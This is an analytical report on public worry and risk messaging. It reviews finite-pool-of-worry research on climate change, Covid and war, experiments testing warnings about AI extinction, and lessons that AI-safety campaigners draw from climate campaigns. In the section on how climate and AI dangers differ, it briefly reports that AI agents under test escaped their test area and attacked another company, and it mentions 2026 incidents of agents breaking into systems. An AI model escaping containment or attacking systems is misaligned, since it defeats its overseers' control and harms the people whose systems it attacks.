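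Suppose a woman rates her worry about climate change 7 out of 10 in January, higher than her worry about any other danger. In February a war breaks out, and she rates her worry about it 9. In March she still rates climate change 7. If a pollster asks her each month to name the country's most important problem, she will name climate change in January and the war after it breaks out, though she is just as worried about climate change as before.

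### Recession, pandemic and war

The 2008 recession gave the hypothesis some support. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites studies in Britain and the United States which found that economic trouble seemed to lower concern about climate change. The British researcher, Lorraine Whitmarsh, thought the displacement showed up as doubt about whether climate change was real or serious. That goes beyond what the hypothesis predicts, because someone too anxious about her job to worry about the climate could still believe it is warming. The recession also overlapped with other events that may have shaken people's belief in climate change, such as the failure of the Copenhagen summit in 2009.

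For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, one of the largest tests during Covid, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of the residents' four ratings of how serious climate change is, three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

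Public discussion in the UK changed far more. Evensen and colleagues searched about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

The largest school strikes, most of Extinction Rebellion's protests and a law committing Britain to net zero emissions all came between the panel's two surveys. Concern could have risen in 2019 and dropped back in 2020, leaving the two readings level. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because hearing about the protests and other climate news was not associated with any significant change in how serious people thought the problem was. But they asked about seriousness, and they acknowledge that questions about feelings would test worry better.

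Sisco and colleagues asked about worry and separated it from attention in their study of the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023). An early version, presented as a poster (Sisco, 2020), lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Three-quarters of the survey responses came from a study that ran from December 2019 to August 2020, so it began before most people had heard of the virus.

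As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The two worries tended to rise together. Some people saw the two dangers as related, but this didn't fully explain why the worries rose together. Another possible explanation is affect generalization, in which worry about one threat spills over to others. Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

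Some research that seems to contradict them measures attention rather than worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that between 2019 and 2021 people tweeted less about climate change when there were more Covid cases and deaths, even though more people were using Twitter. The paper presents this as support for the finite pool of worry, but someone who stops tweeting about a danger may be as worried as before. Surveys of concern differ less than the papers' titles suggest. According to Błaszczyk and Dyczek, one found a small fall in concern in Norway during the pandemic, and another found a rise in several European countries.

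Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own study used war as the competing concern. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine and asked how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half answered 10 for the war, and these people were the most likely to be worried about the climate. After adjustment for age, sex and region, their odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times those of people who answered 5 or below.

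That ratio makes the gap sound wider than it is. Among those who gave the war a 10, 56% were highly concerned about the climate, compared with 44% of those who answered 5 or below and 40% of those in between. People who choose the top of one scale may also tend to choose the top of the next. The researchers have no survey from before the invasion, and some respondents may have been thinking of the war's damage to the environment. The result still fits badly with a finite pool of worry, because if the war had used up people's capacity for worry, those it had hurt most should have had the least left for the climate.

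The evidence on war is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Experiments on support for climate policy also conflict. In one that Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe, Europeans who read messages mentioning Covid or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. In another, thinking about the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. Support for a policy depends partly on what else a government might spend the money on, so support could fall even if worry did not.

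### Does talk of extinction hide AI's present harms?

The same argument broke out over AI in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such talk diverted attention from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge in three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

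Participants saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

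The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12* |
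| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (second) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (second) | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Most of the ratings in the other three rows also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. Perhaps people who have just read that AI might overpower humanity find it easier to believe that it can also take their jobs. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

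The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just missed significance after correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging by the published p-value, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so serious distraction is unlikely. But that experiment included no Britons, so it doesn't fully rule out a real drop in Britain.

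Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, a more careful claim than the paper's title. The ratings also measure what people think AI will do, which is close to worry but not the same. Other experiments have studied how messages about extinction affect fear and support for regulation.

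### Newsrooms and legislatures

A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm as serious without having to choose between them. But an editor can't fit every story on the front page, and legislators have a limited number of days for hearings. If a committee has 20 hearing days a year for technology and uses five of them on extinction, it has 15 left for bias, privacy and everything else, even if no member has become less concerned about those issues.

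The experiments also couldn't measure a slower effect on the public. They added headlines about extinction to whatever else participants had read that week. In a real newspaper, such headlines might replace stories about biased hiring software, and after a few years readers might worry less about bias because they had heard less about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

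Many critics were worried about institutions in the first place. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, said that talk of hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for signs of such a shift in 2023. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to critics like Buolamwini.

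President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million for three years, compared with $0.57 million for five years in 2021. Google searches for AI's critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

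The post calls each of these strands weak. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more newsworthy, so attention to present harms could have grown in 2023, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. A few months is also a short time for foundations and parliaments to change course. A better test would count hearings, front-page stories and grants over several years, and compare countries where extinction dominated the debate with those where it did not.

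### Competing with another alarm

A pandemic or a wave of stories about AI probably won't make people care much less about the climate next year. But it can draw attention away from a climate report released this week, so a campaigner may do better to wait until the other story fades. She has little reason to make her message more frightening, since people probably haven't become less worried about the climate.

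A campaigner who needs a law passed this session may face real competition, because a warning about AI could take up the committee's time without changing any voter's mind. Campaigners against extinction and campaigners against bias could reduce that competition by backing measures that serve both causes, such as independent audits of AI systems.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that worry about climate change held up during Covid because the subject had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry over the previous decade, and people's views of familiar subjects are more stable. The idea that AI could end humanity reached most of the public much more recently, so a recession or a war might displace worry about AI more easily than worry about climate change.

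## How do people respond when told that AI could end humanity?

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, published an early test of warnings about AI, Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. Participants first listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. More than 90% listed nothing related to AI, typically naming climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic.

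*British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), a survey by the policy think tank Rethink Priorities, found similar answers among the British public. About 9% of adults named AI, compared with 58% who named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and 37% pandemics. A warning about AI may therefore raise a risk people have hardly considered, whereas readers of climate news have heard warnings for decades.

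Many more people accept the idea when a pollster suggests it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of respondents agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed most often said that other problems mattered more (36%), and many of them mentioned climate change.

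### Do the warnings raise concern?

Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch participants one news item each, such as a CNN video of Stephen Hawking's warning or a short explainer from the news site Vox. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. On average, 40% of participants also added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or ranked it higher.

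Georgiadis's study had no control group. Participants gave an estimate, watched a video titled "I Tried To Warn You" and then gave another estimate, so they could have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Georgiadis also didn't check whether the higher estimates lasted. In the American climate megastudy, the effects were no longer detectable two weeks later.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a study in which people read arguments that AI is risky, along with a control argument. On average, readers rated every argument, including the control, between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling it was. The argument that experts are worried did worst, which is a problem for campaigners who rely on lists of eminent signatories. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 26% to 0%. When individual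 answers are this erratic, a small before-and-after change means little without a control group.

An Oxford master's student who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna ran a stronger test, funded by Lightspeed Grants. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about how very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article covered only the risks, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

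On every measure of extinction risk, the fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. After reading the fearful article, 9% of people rated the risk "extremely high", the top of the seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the bottom of the scale was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. This agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found with their headlines about extinction.

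Face-to-face warnings seem to have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The book's title presents catastrophe as avoidable, so it isn't strictly a doom message.

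About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They chose from seven ranges of probability to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because the median answer moved up by only one range.

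Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Most of the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority (96% did afterwards). The talk shows that an interested audience can become more worried, but we can infer little from it about people who would never have come.

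Frightening articles can also worsen people's view of AI in general. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. To check that a text could change anyone's views in one sitting, they had a separate group read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 readers whose answers they analysed came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society, but the evidence that they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

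That last result is surprising, since loss of control is close to the subject of the articles. The researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which may account for some of the change or lack of change. The sample of 97 people was also small.

Extinction may be harder to make vivid than other harms because it has no identifiable victims yet, whereas a writer can name a person whom a chatbot has harmed. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

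### Does fear win support for regulation or a pause?

All three of Johanna's articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the one that approves medicines. The differences between the articles weren't significant, although support was highest after the hopeful one and an automatically generated summary on the forum concluded that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations between two articles, so it could have missed a smaller advantage for hope.

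People who felt more fear supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article frightened people less, but it made up for this because readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. The belief that a recommended action will work is called response efficacy, and Bigsby and Albarracín found that it strengthens fear appeals about health.

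The fearful article also raised support, although it said nothing about solutions and, under Witte's model, might have made readers defensive. Perhaps the survey question supplied a solution by describing an agency that could address the threat, which people who read a frightening article in a newspaper would not be asked about.

By contrast, the fearful article was the most effective at building support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hope were less likely to support one. Someone who has just read about promising safety work may see little reason to stop. This resembles Hornsey and Fielding's finding that good news about emissions made people less motivated to cut them. If the pattern holds up, a campaigner who wants a regulator could use either tone, while one who wants a pause has more reason to use fear.

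The link between fear and wanting a pause may not hold up. Johanna randomly assigned which article people read, but not how they felt, and people inclined to distrust technology may both feel more fear and want a pause. Each tone had only one article, so other differences between the texts could explain the results. Johanna also warns that she tested "too many things without robust hypotheses". Still, the results for the mixed article are relevant to the advice to present the threat first and the solution second. That article raised perceived risk less than the fearful one and did not win significantly more support for regulation than either of the others.

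Warnings could also weaken support for particular safeguards. Hou and colleagues found that readers of the "Doomsday" packet became less confident that testing AI systems can prevent harm, though the size of the change is uncertain because the questions again differed before and after. If the finding is right, a frightening article may lower response efficacy for testing, one of the measures campaigners most often request. Readers might then want something stricter, or they might conclude that regulators can't do much. Hou's team didn't ask about policy, so we don't know which.

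In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative American men also doubted that regulation would work, worrying that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Making the danger sound worse would not have answered their objection to the United States regulating alone.

### Do the warnings make people act?

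Johanna asked people whether they intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. People who read either the fearful or the hopeful article had slightly stronger intentions than the control group. Both activities are easy, and she didn't check whether anyone did them. To find out whether a warning about extinction leads people to pressure governments, researchers need to offer them a political action to take.

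Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about human extinction from AI have failed to mobilize the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

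The team used maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. In the simplest scoring method, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling.

Each question therefore adds one plus and one minus, so the scores across all 18 messages sum to zero. Even if every message had made people want to write to their representative immediately, some would have scored below zero, because participants had to pick a worst one every time. There was also no control group that read no messages. The test therefore shows that Americans found messages about extinction less compelling than messages about jobs, but it can't show that messages about extinction had no effect. The method doesn't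 support the researchers' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme."

They also didn't measure whether the messages led people to act. Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This suggests that a message about jobs could do best in the comparison without leading people to take political action.

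Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth can make AI more powerful, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. The claim that people avoid reminders of death fits poorly with the experiments above, in which people who read or watched such warnings generally became more worried. The third reason is the most convincing because it also explains why stories about a single victim do well.

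Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab describes its randomized controlled trial of 11 arguments about AI, including job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance, environmental damage and extinction. The 3,467 participants were reportedly British adults surveyed in March 2026. The environmental argument made people most willing to act, and the extinction argument made them least willing. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower than the environment.

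On the Lab's index of willingness to act, the environment reportedly scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores are probably not percentages of people, since a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each argument against the best one. The meaning of 14 then depends on where zero lies. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30% of people who read no argument would act, and that 40% of those who read about the environment would. If zero means no gain over the control group, a score of 14 for extinction means that 31.4% would act. If the index instead sets the weakest argument at 0 and the strongest at 100 on each of several questions, then averages the results, extinction could score 14 even if 38% would act. The ranking shows that extinction moved people less than the other ten arguments, but the score alone doesn't show whether it moved them more than no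 argument at all.

Participants in the trial could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter reportedly did. Signing is a much better outcome measure than a rating, but the total combines people who read different arguments. If the Lab divided participants evenly, about 300 people read each argument, and the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences between neighbouring arguments in the ranking could easily be due to chance.

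Anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety were. This fits the social identity model of collective action, which also stresses anger over fear. When a new data centre is proposed, people can blame a company, defend a water supply and ask a council to refuse permission. People warned about extinction may find it harder to say who should do what. The environmental argument may have done better both because people minded the harm more and because they could see how to win. The trial can't separate these explanations, because its arguments differed in both respects.

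The kind of action a message prompts also matters. Someone angry about a data centre's use of water may campaign for a limit on water, which would do nothing about dangerous AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they admit that it could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots. Campaigners who choose a message only because it ranks highest may prompt a lot of action that does not address catastrophic risks.

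In a larger trial, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects, rather than extinction, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize. A trial of the same size could answer the question that the rankings do not answer, by giving people either a warning about extinction or an unrelated text and counting the signatures in each group.

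### Who ran the experiments?

Many people who study these messages have a stake in the answer. The table lists the main tests of warnings about extinction or catastrophe.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcomes | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | 500 Americans and Dutch people | Same people beforehand | Perceived risk | Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the risk |
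| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Control group | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause, intentions | Oxford student with a grant from Lightspeed Grants |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Other messages | Most and least compelling message | Authors from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, who call for public pressure on AI policy |
| Social Change Lab, in Waging Nonviolence | 3,467 people | Randomized groups | Willingness to act, petition | Researchers who advise campaigners |
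| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | Same people beforehand | Perceived risk, global priority | The speaker was a co-author |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans | Same people beforehand | Views of AI | Public research funds in the United States and South Korea |

Having a stake in a result doesn't make it wrong, and the interests here differ. The Observatory and Soares want people to take extinction seriously, and both report that their warnings work. Trippenbach and colleagues also believe the danger is real, but they report that talking about it is a poor way to win support. This counts somewhat in their favour, although they use their result to argue for a rival strategy.

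Social Change Lab's stake in the result is less obvious. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, the Lab promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use immediately and lists Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. In 2026, over a third of that fund's grants have gone to groups that campaign on data centres and AI, according to Waging Nonviolence, where the Lab reported its trial. The trial's most effective argument was the one that suits those groups best. Random assignment protects the comparison between arguments, but the Lab still chose how to word them, and a well-written paragraph about water could beat a clumsy one about superintelligence.

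### Has 2026 changed the baseline?

Public opinion was already moving before the AI security incidents of summer 2026. The British think tank IPPR reported in the spring that concern about AI was "rising sharply" and that people now saw it as one of the biggest global risks. This concern covers jobs, children's safety and much else, so the finding doesn't show how many more people expect extinction. In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the share of people concerned about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls, and that people ranked AI well below problems such as war and climate change.

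The incidents could have raised fear of extinction, or only fear of hacking. Comparing a new poll with an old one from another pollster won't show which. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 59% agreed with the 2023 statement about extinction, while 70% agreed with the identically worded statement in a YouGov poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares cite. If a third pollster found 70% today, agreement could have risen 11 points or not changed. A fair test would have the same pollster repeat the question and also ask people to name dangers without prompting, as Rethink Priorities did in Britain.

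The incidents may also have changed how well warnings work. If people found extinction unconvincing because they had no example of AI escaping human control, news of agents breaking into computer systems may have made it easier to imagine, and the rankings from October 2025 and March 2026 may be out of date. Or people who have followed the news may have less to learn from another warning, so the same article would now raise their estimates by less. Researchers who repeat the experiments will need to recruit the control group in the same weeks as the readers, or they will attribute the effects of the news to the message.

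## How far does the climate experience carry over to warnings about AI?

Few experiments have tested AI warnings, so campaigners often borrow from the climate movement, which has been trying out messages for decades. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who told people worried about AI to copy what works for climate activists, which he thought was "panic, lobbying, and outrage". But a climate finding will hold for AI only if it depends on something the two dangers share.

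### Where the two dangers differ

Climate campaigners can truthfully say that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and hearing this slightly strengthens people's belief in it. AI campaigners can't say anything similar about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts in universities and industry say science doesn't support claims of imminent danger to the whole species. But Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The research on consensus messages is therefore unlikely to carry over to AI, and campaigners who want to be honest have to acknowledge that experts are divided.

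Climate change also does visible damage now, whereas extinction has not happened and so cannot be photographed. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, which Social Change Lab published in Waging Nonviolence in mid-2025, listed a galvanizing disaster among the things an AI movement still lacked. A possible example came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test area and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Yet Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on AI, said in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that she could not believe how far she had to scroll to find the news. Most people may not notice an incident that alarms specialists if nobody is visibly hurt. Findings about pictures of floods and local disasters are therefore less likely to hold for warnings about extinction, though they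 may hold for warnings about the damage AI already does.

Warnings about AI also involve a shorter time scale. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at almost everything) "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". A danger this close should feel more personal than the climate of 2100, so findings that depend on climate change seeming distant are less likely to apply. The problem with deadlines is more likely to carry over. If 2030 passes safely, people may treat the warning as they treated failed predictions of climate collapse, even though a safe decade wouldn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

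AI companies talk about the dangers of their products differently from how oil companies did. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, told Transformer that oil companies had knowingly lied about fossil fuels. The heads of several AI companies say publicly that their products could be catastrophic, but keep building them. This makes the warnings more credible to some people, while others see them as advertising. Either way, campaigners have companies to blame, so the finding that anger drives protest probably carries over to AI.

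The worry that industry benefits from fatalism also carries over to AI. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the organisers da Rui and Fournes describe the belief that nobody can stop the AI race as a self-fulfilling prophecy. They don't estimate how many people believe it, and there turned out to be fewer climate fatalists than critics feared.

### Is there an equivalent of a tenth of a degree?

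The best answer to climate fatalism is that each tenth of a degree matters. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, denies that anything similar is true of superintelligence. He argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide ban would prevent it. Someone who accepts this and thinks a ban unlikely has a good reason to give up, but the same reasoning about climate change would be a mistake.

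But even if the outcome is all or nothing, its probability can change by degrees. If compulsory safety tests cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, they would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive. Slowing AI development would also help if researchers used the extra time to learn how to control these systems, which is the reasoning behind a pause.

Climate campaigners can point to measured emissions and lower forecasts of warming. AI campaigners have little to show supporters between the start of a campaign and a treaty, because nobody can see a risk fall from 10% to 9%, and experts don't agree that it was 10% in the first place. Fatalism is therefore more likely to be a problem for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners.

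### Will the warning become partisan?

Much of the resistance to dire climate messages came from American conservatives, but warnings about AI still draw support across party lines to a surprising degree. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a campaigner who lists endorsers of a shared declaration on AI, from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. For now, conservatives are probably less likely to reject a warning about AI than one about the climate.

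AI risk could quickly become a partisan issue. Sanders and two Democrats in the House, Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari, are behind the American bills to ban superintelligence. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Ansari called for putting a ban at the top of "the Democratic agenda", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Trump administration has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models. If voters come to see a ban as a Democratic policy, the climate findings on partisan resistance are more likely to apply. De Simone, who worked on environmental policy before AI, says campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

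### What can a frightened person do?

People worried about the climate can slightly reduce emissions by insulating their houses or not flying, but people worried about superintelligence can do almost nothing comparable privately. Cancelling a chatbot subscription won't stop a company from building superintelligence, and no household precaution protects against extinction. Few people doubt that they can take public action (self-efficacy), since nearly anyone can sign a petition. Whether they do so depends mainly on whether they believe that public action works (response efficacy) and that enough others will join in (collective efficacy).

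The climate and health finding that frightened people need a remedy they believe in is therefore more likely to hold for AI. It is harder to apply, because campaigners have to persuade people to believe in the remedy without exaggerating. The table lists what campaigners currently ask people to do. The petition figure comes from ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*. The email figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and declare the conflict of interest. The information on the November march comes from News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

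| Action | Scale so far | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign ControlAI's petition for binding rules | More than 200,000 people | No binding British law |
| Email a politician | More than 10,000 emails from British supporters | About 5 to 10 more lawmakers backed ControlAI's statement |
| March in London | About 300 people in February 2026, "hundreds" in November | Press coverage |
| Back a treaty to halt advanced AI | Campaigns in more than 15 countries | No treaty |

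By these figures, it takes 1,000 to 2,000 emails to win one lawmaker's signature. Meetings work far better. lgonza reports that about half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after meeting ControlAI's staff, online or in person. An ordinary supporter can't easily do the same, and a campaigner who tells her that her email will change her representative's mind is probably wrong.

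Emails may also matter by showing politicians that voters care, even if none of them contains a new argument. da Rui and Fournes say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. This is one politician, described by an organisation appealing for money, but climate campaigning offers a larger precedent. lgonza recounts how Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs after 2005, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008. The letters weren't the only cause, since most politicians already accepted that the climate was a problem.

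A treaty is the hardest remedy to believe in. da Rui and Fournes list five things it needs: visible public support, agreement among elites that pausing is responsible, political will in several major powers, a technical plan that is ready to use, and an organisation able to turn a crisis into political action. They think a movement can mainly help with the first, third and fifth. If, to use invented numbers, each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3%. A movement that raised the three it can help with to 80% would increase the total to about 13%, so the effort would still probably fail. In reality, meeting one condition makes the others more likely, so the true odds may be higher.

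There is little direct evidence on whether people believe actions such as petitions and marches work. The hopeful article in Johanna's experiment made readers more confident that regulation would work, but she didn't test whether they thought a petition or march could lead to regulation.

### The record so far

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's present harms, organised the February march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and each supplied about half of the marchers. The organisers called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI's dangers. By comparison, millions joined the climate strikes of 2019.

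PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street on 21 November. There is no precise count of the marchers, so it's hard to tell whether the summer's security incidents had brought out more people. The marchers seemed to expect disbelief. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes one of them, a 33-year-old called Chris, who said he knew that his fears sounded "very crazy and very science fiction".

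Far more people have acted against the data centres that run AI. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an advocacy newsletter by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 47 measures and reports that 77% of 265,967 votes, from about 205,000 people, went to restrictions. About as many people signed ControlAI's petition, but the votes also changed local rules.

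Few of these voters needed to believe anything about superintelligence to support limits on data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash to electricity bills, noise and similar effects as well as to AI itself. The limits may also do little to slow AI. The National Law Review notes that many apply only to large projects or for a limited period, demand for data centres remains strong, and existing sites may become more valuable. Still, the votes gave people a victory they could see within a day, which the extinction campaign can rarely offer.

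Lawmakers have responded much more readily to talk of extinction than the public has. ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024 with no existing connections. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed gave the figure as "more than 125". lgonza compares this with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year compared with ControlAI's 94. The comparison somewhat overstates ControlAI's relative success, because Zero Hour asked politicians to back a specific bill rather than a statement.

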